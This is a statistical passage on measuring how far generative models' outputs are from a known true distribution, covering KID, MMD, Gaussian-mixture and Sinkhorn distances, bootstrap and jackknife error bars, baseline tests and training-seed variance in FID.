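X and X′ are independent draws from one distribution, and Y and Y′ from the other. Each term is an average over pairs of points. If the estimate leaves out pairs that match a point with itself, it is unbiased at any sample size, so two samples of the true distribution give zero on average, though individual estimates can be negative.

Bińkowski and colleagues chose the kernel (x·y/d + 1)³ for KID. When they compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, KID was already close to zero with 2,000 images, while FID was still about 8.1 with 10,000.

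Multiplying out the cube shows what KID measures. It equals

(3/d)‖Δ₁‖² + (3/d²)‖Δ₂‖² + (1/d³)‖Δ₃‖²

where Δ₁ holds the differences between the two means, Δ₂ the differences between the average products of two coordinates, and Δ₃ those between the average products of three. KID is therefore zero whenever all moments up to the third agree. Bińkowski and colleagues point out the advantage over FID, which is that KID also compares skewness. But N(0, I) and the coin-tossing model are both symmetric and agree in all three kinds of moment, so their KID is exactly 0, as is their FID with exact moments. The 4,096 points from the moment-matching construction also have a KID of 0 if the target is Gaussian.

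A Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), avoids this limit in principle, because its MMD is zero only for equal distributions. In practice, the result depends heavily on the width σ. For a true distribution N(0, I) in 100 dimensions and a model that shifts the mean by 1, two independent points are about 14 apart. With σ = 10, MMD² is 0.0036. With σ = 1, the kernel is close to zero for nearly all pairs and MMD² is about 4 × 10⁻²⁵, far too small to estimate. With a very wide kernel, MMD² approaches the squared difference between the means divided by σ² and hardly reflects anything else. According to Gallegati and colleagues, the measure that Jayasumana and colleagues proposed in place of FID uses CLIP features with σ fixed at 10.

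MMD² is not in units of distance, but for a Gaussian kernel, σ² × MMD² is a lower bound on squared W2. The kernel maps points to vectors, multiplying the distances between them by at most 1/σ, and MMD is the distance between the two distributions' average vectors. Moving the points of one distribution onto the other therefore changes the average vector by at most the root-mean-square movement divided by σ. For the shift of 1, where squared W2 is 1, the bound is 0.36 with σ = 10 and 0.99 with σ = 100. For the coin-tossing model in 100 dimensions, the bound is only about 0.0002 with σ = 10.

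This lower bound has an unbiased estimate, unlike FID and the sliced distance. If the true distribution is Gaussian or a Gaussian mixture, there is a formula for the average similarity between any point and that distribution. Using the formula instead of a reference sample leaves only the sampling error of the model's outputs.

### Gaussian mixtures and the Sinkhorn divergence

FID fits one Gaussian to each set of features. WaM, the measure that Luzi and colleagues propose, fits a mixture of several:

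1. Take the logarithm of each feature and fit a Gaussian mixture to each set of images. For Inception features, Luzi and colleagues chose 15 components.
2. Apply the Gaussian formula to every pair of components, one from each mixture.
3. Find the cheapest way to move the weights of one mixture's components onto those of the other, using the values from step 2 as costs.

WaM can therefore detect differences between clusters that FID misses. Step 3 is restricted to couplings that are Gaussian mixtures, so the result is never below the W2 between the two fitted mixtures. But it can be above or below the W2 between the actual feature distributions, because the fit may miss real differences or introduce false ones. With one component, the method is the Gaussian formula, which gives a lower bound when the moments are exact. With one narrow component for every data point, it becomes the plug-in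 estimate, which is too large on average.

The number of components can greatly change the result. The squared W2 between N(0, 1) and the coin toss is 0.40. The method gives 2 if one component describes N(0, 1) and two narrow ones describe the coin toss. It gives 0.40 if two components also describe N(0, 1), with the means and variances of its positive and negative halves.

Fitting 15 full covariance matrices in 2,048 dimensions is also difficult with 50,000 images, since each component has only about 3,300 on average. Squared WaM between ImageNet's training and validation photographs was 237.0, or 63% of the 378.4 for images from the generator BigGAN. The corresponding FID values were 3.7 and 55.7, a ratio of only 7%.

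This high baseline weakens one of the paper's main arguments. Luzi and colleagues made invisible changes to the validation photographs to shift the mean of their features. FID rose 12.7-fold and squared WaM only 1.2-fold, which they take as a sign that WaM is more robust. But FID rose from 3.7 to 46.6 and squared WaM from 237.0 to 280.0, so each rose by about 43, and the ratios depend largely on the starting values. The equal increases don't prove equal sensitivity, because the logarithms in step 1 put the two measures on different scales.

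The method is more attractive when the true distribution is a known Gaussian mixture, as in Wang and Yu's experiments, because one can use the target's exact components and fit a mixture only to the model's outputs.

The *Sinkhorn divergence* takes the penalised transport cost between two distributions, computed by Sinkhorn's algorithm, and subtracts half the cost of matching each distribution with itself, so that equal distributions get zero. It approaches squared W2 and takes on its sampling problems as the penalty shrinks, and approaches the squared distance between the means as the penalty grows. Berthet and colleagues found that the divergence needed fewer images than FID, but not by an order of magnitude. They estimated the subtracted terms from independent halves of the data, which doubles the number of images needed. Like Papp and Sherlock's centred estimator, the divergence removes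 much of the bias but is not guaranteed to give an upper or lower bound in general.

### Direction of error and sample need

The table compares the measures with squared W2 in the space where one computes them.

| Measure | Direction of error | Sample need | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling bound | Never below squared W2 on average | Often about 1,000 pairs, in any dimension | Proving that a model is close to the truth |
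| KL and reverse KL | Unbiased, but not a distance | Depends on how much the log ratio varies | Models and targets with computable densities |
| Classifier accuracy | Understates how distinguishable the distributions are | Enough to train a good classifier | Detecting a difference of any kind |
| d × squared sliced distance (MIND/3) | Lower bound with unlimited samples; finite samples push it up | About 5,000 in the image tests | Comparing checkpoints during training |
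| σ² × MMD² with a Gaussian kernel | Unbiased estimate of a lower bound | Depends strongly on the kernel width | Detecting differences when a suitable width is known |
| KID | Unbiased, but zero if the first three moments agree | 1,000 to 2,000 in the image tests | Comparing image models with few samples |
| Gaussian-mixture distance | Either direction | 50,000 in the image tests, and still a high baseline | Targets that are known mixtures |
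| Sinkhorn divergence | Either direction, depending on the penalty | Somewhat below FID's | Low-dimensional data with too many points for exact matching |

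## How should sampling variability be reported?

An error bar shows how much a result would change if someone repeated part of the experiment, so the reader has to know which part. When the true distribution is known, the experiment can have up to four sources of randomness.

| What changes | How to see its effect | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Model samples (generation seed) | Generate several sets of outputs from one network | More outputs |
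| Reference samples | Draw several reference sets from the true distribution | A larger reference set, or exact formulas |
| Random projections, for sliced distances | Recompute with new directions | More directions |
| Training seed | Train several networks | More networks |

Repeating only one random part of an evaluation does not measure or reduce the error from the other parts. In the running example, the true distribution is N(0, 1), the model is N(0.5, 1.2²), and the Gaussian formula gives 0.29. If a researcher scores ten sets of 10,000 outputs against the same 10,000 reference points, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.0125, so the standard error of their average would appear to be 0.004. But all ten scores share the error from the reference sample, and the actual standard error is 0.011. Using the exact mean and variance of N(0, 1) would remove this shared error.

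Bench, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation into using stochastic embedding representations for evaluating the trustworthiness of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, computed FID 20 times on the same images, each time switching off random parts of the Inception network. They hoped that a wide spread would reveal images that the network handles badly. The standard deviation was 0.009 for ImageNet photographs and 0.35 for mammograms, but FID also rose from 8 to 365, so the standard deviation was about 0.1% of FID in both cases. Because the images were the same in every run, this spread does not measure sampling error.

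Error bars of this kind don't account for bias or wrong assumptions. For model B in Bińkowski and colleagues' example, the bias at 50,000 samples was about 40 times the standard deviation. Pierret and Galerne's estimate assumes that a model's outputs are Gaussian, and their standard deviations over 25 draws don't reflect whether that assumption holds.

### Limit laws for the Gaussian formula

For the Gaussian formula, the standard error can be calculated. Rippl, Munk and Sturm (2015), in *Limit laws of the empirical Wasserstein distance*, proved that if the two distributions are different Gaussians, and n samples from one meet the exact moments of the other, then for large n

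√n × (estimate − true value) is approximately N(0, v²)

If the two covariance matrices have the same principal axes, then

v² = 4 Σᵢ δᵢ²λᵢ + 2 Σᵢ λᵢ(√λᵢ − √λ′ᵢ)²

where δᵢ is the difference between the means along axis i, λᵢ is the variance of the sampled distribution, and λ′ᵢ is that of the known one.

The one-dimensional example shows where the formula comes from. A sample with mean a and standard deviation s gives the estimate a² + (s − 1)².

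1. Near a = 0.5, a small error in a changes the estimate by 2 × 0.5 = 1 times as much. The variance of a is 1.44/n, so this contributes 1.44/n.
2. Near s = 1.2, a small error in s changes the estimate by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 times as much. The variance of s is about 0.72/n, so this contributes 0.16 × 0.72/n = 0.1152/n.
3. For Gaussian samples a and s are independent, so the contributions add up to v² = 1.5552.

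At n = 10,000 the standard error is √(1.5552/10,000) = 0.0125, and a 95% interval is 0.29 ± 0.024. The bias is only about 0.0002. If the researcher also replaces N(0, 1) with 10,000 samples from it, the constant 1.5552 rises to 2.635 and the standard error rises to 0.016.

The theorem gives a 1/√n rate as n grows in any fixed number of dimensions, but with 2,048 Inception features the bias can be far larger than the standard error at the usual sample sizes. The theorem also requires both distributions to vary in every direction, which the Gaussian textures do not. Rippl and colleagues report very similar results in simulations without this condition, but their proof does not cover such cases.

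### Why the law changes for a perfect model

If the model is also N(0, 1), the formula is at its minimum of zero. A small error in a or s has no first-order effect, so v² is 0. Only the squared errors remain, so the estimate varies on a scale of 1/n instead of 1/√n. Rippl and colleagues prove that n times the estimate approaches a fixed distribution that is not normal.

In one dimension, that distribution is Z₁² + ½Z₂², where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard Gaussian variables. The first term comes from the mean and the second from the standard deviation. At n = 10,000, a perfect model therefore scores 0.00015 on average, and 95% of its scores are below 0.00046.

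Suppose a nearly perfect model has the right standard deviation but a mean that is off by 0.008. At n = 10,000, the first-order and second-order errors are about equally large, so neither law describes the estimate well. A normal interval is reliable only when the estimate is far above the same-distribution baseline.

### Bootstrapping

The *bootstrap* estimates a standard error from a single sample. It draws n points from the n outputs with replacement, recomputes the measure, and repeats this a few hundred times. The standard deviation of the recomputed values is the estimated standard error. Rippl and colleagues prove that this works for the Gaussian formula when the two distributions differ.

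It fails when they coincide. Suppose the true mean and the model's mean are both 0. The sample mean a will still be off by about 1/√n, and the mean of a resample will be a + e, where e is about as large as a. The bootstrap measures how the squared mean changes from sample to resample:

(a + e)² − a² = 2ae + e²

In the real experiment the starting point is exactly 0, so only the e² term exists. The bootstrap adds a 2ae term, which depends on the value a happens to take and remains about as large as e² as n grows. *Inference on Functionals under First Order Degeneracy* (2019) proves that the ordinary bootstrap fails in this way for a wide class of estimates whose first derivative is zero.

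The remedy is to resample fewer than n points. With m points, e grows to about 1/√m while a stays near 1/√n. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the unwanted term has about a seventh of the spread of e². Rippl and colleagues prove that this works if m grows with n but m/n goes to zero. The resampled values describe a sample of size m, and multiplying them by m/n gives the spread at size n. The theorem doesn't determine which m to use for a given n.

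The bootstrap also shifts FID upward, even when the model is far from perfect. *Bernoulli Flow Models* (2026) reports an FID of 5.86 for generated bedrooms, which is below its 95% bootstrap interval of 6.03 to 6.22. According to the paper, this happens because resampling repeats some images and omits others, leaving fewer distinct images in each resample.

Each bootstrap resample adds more sampling error to the error already in the original sample. The bootstrap average was 6.14, which is 0.28 above the original FID of 5.86, so the original is itself probably about 0.28 too high. Reflecting the bootstrap interval around 5.86 corrects for this by moving the interval down, to roughly 5.50 to 5.69 for the FID with unlimited generated images. The competing model had an FID of 6.21 and a bootstrap average of 6.48, so its bias is nearly the same, and correcting both scores barely changes the gap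 between the two models.

*When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) tries to avoid the shift by enlarging the resamples. A resample of n points from a pool of n contains about 63% of the pool's distinct points, so the paper draws 15,823 points to get about 10,000 distinct images. The bias of such a resample doesn't quite match that of an ordinary sample of 10,000. If the pool also has 15,823 images, the sampling errors from drawing the pool and from resampling it together give the bias of an ordinary sample half that size, about 7,900.

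### The jackknife and where its interval is centred

For W2 between matched samples, Papp and Sherlock use the *jackknife*. It leaves out one point from each sample, recomputes the estimate, and does this for every i from 1 to n. If Fᵢ is the estimate without the i-th points and F̄ is the average of these n values, the estimated variance is

((n − 1)/n) × Σᵢ (Fᵢ − F̄)²

The three draws used earlier from each distribution, 0, 1 and −1 from N(0, 1) and 2, −1 and 0.5 from the model, gave a squared W2 of 0.42. Leaving out the first, second or third draw from both samples changes this to 0.125, 3.125 or 1, respectively. The jackknife standard error is 1.78, about four times the estimate, so three draws from each distribution provide almost no information about the distance.

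Solving n separate matching problems from scratch would take about n⁴ steps. Papp and Sherlock reduce this to about n³, the same order as a single matching, by adjusting the solution to the full problem. To leave out the i-th point of each sample, they lower the cost of pairing those two points until the best matching must include the pair, then drop the pair from the total.

The jackknife variance tends to be too large. In tests on the centred estimator U, which subtracts the baseline from the plug-in estimate, it was at worst about twice the true variance, which makes the standard error about 40% too large. The overestimate grew as the two distributions became more alike. With at least 100 points per sample, the 95% intervals contained the average of U at least 95% of the time.

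The average of U is not the true distance, and neither is the average of the plug-in estimate. In *Distributional Limit Theory for Optimal Transport*, del Barrio, González-Sanz and colleagues (2025) explain that under mild conditions the plug-in estimate of squared W2 varies around its own average like a Gaussian, on a scale of 1/√n. An interval based on this law is therefore for that average. It can be used for the true distance only if the bias shrinks faster than 1/√n.

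A confidence interval for the average estimate reliably covers the true distance only if the bias is small compared with the interval's width, which shrinks as 1/√n for sample size n. In one dimension this holds if the tails are well behaved. In d dimensions the bias can shrink as slowly as n^(−2/d), which is no faster than 1/√n once d reaches 4. With five or more dimensions, a larger sample can make the interval more likely to miss the true distance, because the interval narrows faster than the bias shrinks. For the perfect model in 100 dimensions, a correct 95% interval for the average estimate of W2 lies entirely above 11, although the true distance is 0.

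The upper end of a confidence interval for the average plug-in estimate of squared W2 is also an upper confidence limit for squared W2 itself, because that average is never below the true value. The lower end is not necessarily a lower confidence limit for squared W2.

The Gaussian law has exceptions too, since it requires distributions whose probability isn't split into separate pieces. In the earlier example of a perfect sampler for two narrow modes, the unequal split adds an amount to squared W2 that averages 1.8 with a standard deviation of 1.35 and can never be negative, so a bell curve describes it poorly. For identical distributions in many dimensions, Papp and Sherlock know of no suitable limit law. When the law is unknown, they suggest Chebyshev's inequality, which gives a 95% interval about 2.3 times as wide as the Gaussian one.

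### Testing a model against the baseline

A known true distribution offers a test that needs no limit law:

1. Draw B pairs of samples from the true distribution, with the same sizes as in the model's evaluation.
2. Compute the measure for each pair. This gives B baseline values.
3. Compute the measure once for the model's outputs and a fresh sample from the true distribution.
4. Count how many baseline values are at least as large as the model's value, and calculate

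p = (1 + number of baseline values at least as large) / (B + 1)

If the model is perfect, its value comes from the same distribution as the B baseline values, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 values. The chance that p is 0.05 or less is therefore at most 5%, for any sample size, dimension or measure. With B = 99, the smallest possible p is 0.01. If the evaluation uses exact moments or one fixed reference sample, the baseline has to use the same ones.

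In the one-dimensional example, a model's score of 0.29 from 10,000 outputs would exceed every baseline value, 95% of which are below 0.00046.

The comparison should also cover the lower end of the baseline, because a bad model can score below it. In 100 dimensions, the collapsed model, which always produces the same output, has a plug-in estimate of 100, while the baseline values lie above 125. Counting only the baseline values larger than the model's estimate would give p = 1. A two-sided version calculates p in both directions and doubles the smaller one.

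A *permutation test* is the usual choice when only a fixed dataset is available. It pools the real and generated points, shuffles their labels, and recomputes the measure after each shuffle. Chen tests for differences with ZID this way, using the same p-value formula with shuffles in place of baseline pairs. For optimised noise images, none of the 499 shuffles gave a ZID score as high as the original labels did, so p was 1/500 = 0.002. For held-out photographs, p was 0.328.

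Both tests are valid for finite samples, but baseline pairs contain only true samples, while each shuffled group mixes true and generated points, so the permutation test's comparison values depend on the model. For the collapsed model, a shuffled group would have about 500 identical points and 500 Gaussian ones. The identical points in the two groups match each other at zero distance, which brings the estimate well below 100, so the permutation test would detect the collapse even if it only rejected unusually high values.

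The baseline test is still more informative when the true distribution is known. One set of baseline values works for every model and shows what a perfect model would score. Neither test measures the size of the error. With enough samples, almost any trained network would fail, but a network whose error the measure cannot detect would pass at any sample size.

### How much training seeds matter

All these methods treat the trained network as fixed. *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation* (2026) reports bootstrap intervals for FID, such as 0.320 to 0.354 for one model, and is unusually clear that they "do not estimate train-seed variance".

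Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained several hundred image generators to measure how much FID varies. They used SiT, a family of networks that learn to turn noise into ImageNet pictures. In the main experiment, they trained 25 networks that differed only in training seed, generated ten sets of 50,000 images from each network, and computed the FID of each set (250 in total).

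The average FID was 34.74. The standard deviation was 0.137 between sets from the same network and 0.438 between the networks' averages, which is 3.2 times as large. Individual scores ranged from 33.59 (best) to 35.69 (worst), although only the seeds differed.

To find the cause, they fixed some sources of randomness and varied the others.

| What varied between training runs | Networks | Standard deviation between networks |
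|---|---|---|
| Everything | 25 | 0.438 |
| Noise added to the images during training | 25 | 0.336 |
| Initial weights | 25 | 0.294 |
| Order of the training data | 24 | 0.221 |
| Only rounding differences in the hardware | 24 | 0.047 |

Rounding differences changed the final weights by 5% to 6% but hardly affected FID. Most of the 0.047 variation in average FID is sampling error, because averages of ten evaluations would vary by about 0.038 even if the networks were identical.

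Initial weights that work well with one choice of data order and training noise don't reliably work well with another. Dufour and colleagues combined ten sets of initial weights with 15 choices of data order and training noise. The initial weights that did best on average came first for only 5 of the 15 choices.

Larger models and longer training reduced FID and its spread by similar factors. Across four model sizes with 19 checkpoints each, the coefficient of variation of FID between networks ranged from 0.74% to 2.06%, with a median of 1.30%. For the largest model, the luckiest network needed half as many training steps as the unluckiest to reach the same FID. Researchers who train each method only once could therefore report a twofold speed-up that is due entirely to chance.

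Tuning the strength of classifier-free guidance separately for each network and generation seed lowered the coefficient of variation from 1.26% to 0.67%. It also changed which networks looked best, and 8 of the 25 moved by at least five places. The ratio of training spread to generation spread fell to 1.9.

These figures come from one architecture, one training method and one dataset, and Dufour and colleagues call the 1.3% a calibration target for that combination. The ratio also depends on the measure. Training seeds mattered more than generation seeds for FID with DINOv2 features and for three other scores, but less for recall. The ratio of 3.2 may not hold for empirical W2 on a Gaussian target, so it would need to be measured there. The study does show that the spread over generation seeds can be a small part of the total spread.

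### More networks or more samples?

Suppose someone trains N networks and evaluates K independent sets of outputs from each. If σ_train is the standard deviation between networks and σ_gen the standard deviation between sets from one network, the average of all NK values has

standard error² = σ_train²/N + σ_gen²/(NK)

More generation seeds reduce only the second term. With standard deviations of 3.2 and 1, ten evaluations can give very different precision:

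| Networks | Sets per network | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | √(10.24 + 0.1) = 3.2 |
| 5 | 2 | √(2.048 + 0.1) = 1.5 |
| 10 | 1 | √(1.024 + 0.1) = 1.1 |

Training usually takes much more compute than evaluation. If training one network takes c times as much compute as generating and scoring one set, the best number of sets per network, K, for a fixed compute budget is (σ_gen/σ_train) × √c. With c = 100 and σ_train/σ_gen = 3.2, K is about three.

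σ_train can't be estimated from one network. With N ≥ 2 networks, one can average the K values for each network, take the standard deviation of these averages and divide by √N. The result already includes both terms of the formula. For small N, the 95% interval should use Student's t-distribution, which replaces the usual factor of 1.96 with 2.78 for five networks and 4.30 for three.

For Wang and Yu's 40-mode target, the standard deviations over three seeds correspond to standard errors of 0.17 and 0.90 in the average W1 values for the two training objectives. The averages differ by 1.24 with a standard error of 0.92, which isn't enough to say that one objective is better.

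The number of training seeds needed depends on the claim. Reporting the error of a single released network requires only generation seeds, but recommending a training method requires training several networks. If two samplers use the same network, as in the texture study, it is best to calculate the difference in error between them for each network and then average the differences, because this cancels any training luck that affects both samplers equally.

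### Is a 1.3% difference inconclusive?

Dufour and colleagues recommend treating any FID gap below about 1.3% as inconclusive. That threshold is too low for comparing two single runs, because both vary. If each run's FID has a standard deviation of 1.3%, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.3% = 1.84%. A gap must exceed 1.96 × 1.84%, or about 3.6%, to be significant at the 95% level.

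Two runs of the same recipe will differ by more than 1.3% about 48% of the time. The practical advice in the paper and on the project page by Dufour and colleagues is to use a threshold of 2%, which identical recipes would exceed 28% of the time. Elsewhere, the paper puts the threshold at 3% to 4%, which agrees with this calculation.

With five networks per recipe, the threshold falls to 1.6% if the 1.3% standard deviation is known in advance, or about 1.9% if it must be estimated from the ten networks. Dufour and colleagues also give a formula for the 95% interval around an average over N networks, ±0.0254 × FID/√N. They state that at an FID of 15, narrowing the interval below ±0.1 takes at least 25 networks. Their formula gives 15 networks for the median spread and about 26 for a spread near the top of their range.

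### A reporting checklist

The table lists what a reader needs to interpret a result, with an invented example. In the example, the true distribution is N(0, 1), and five networks trained with the same recipe have average scores of 0.25, 0.31, 0.27, 0.34 and 0.28.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimator | Gaussian formula for squared W2, with the exact mean and variance of N(0, 1) |
| Sample sizes | 10,000 outputs per evaluation; no reference sample |
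| Baseline | 99 sets of 10,000 draws from N(0, 1), scored in the same way: average 0.00015; all ten model scores exceed all 99 (p = 0.01 for each) |
| Seeds | 5 training seeds, with 2 generation seeds each |
| Standard deviation | 0.035 between the networks' averages; about 0.0125 between sets from one network |
| Standard error | 0.035/√5 = 0.016 for the overall average |
| Result and 95% interval | 0.29, from 0.25 to 0.33 (Student's t, 5 networks) |
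| Direction of known bias | Sampling raises the estimate by about 0.0002; the formula gives too low a value if the true distribution and the model differ in more than location and scale |

The interval is for the average result of this recipe. The third network alone would give 0.27 with a 95% interval of about ±0.017, because only the generation seeds would vary.
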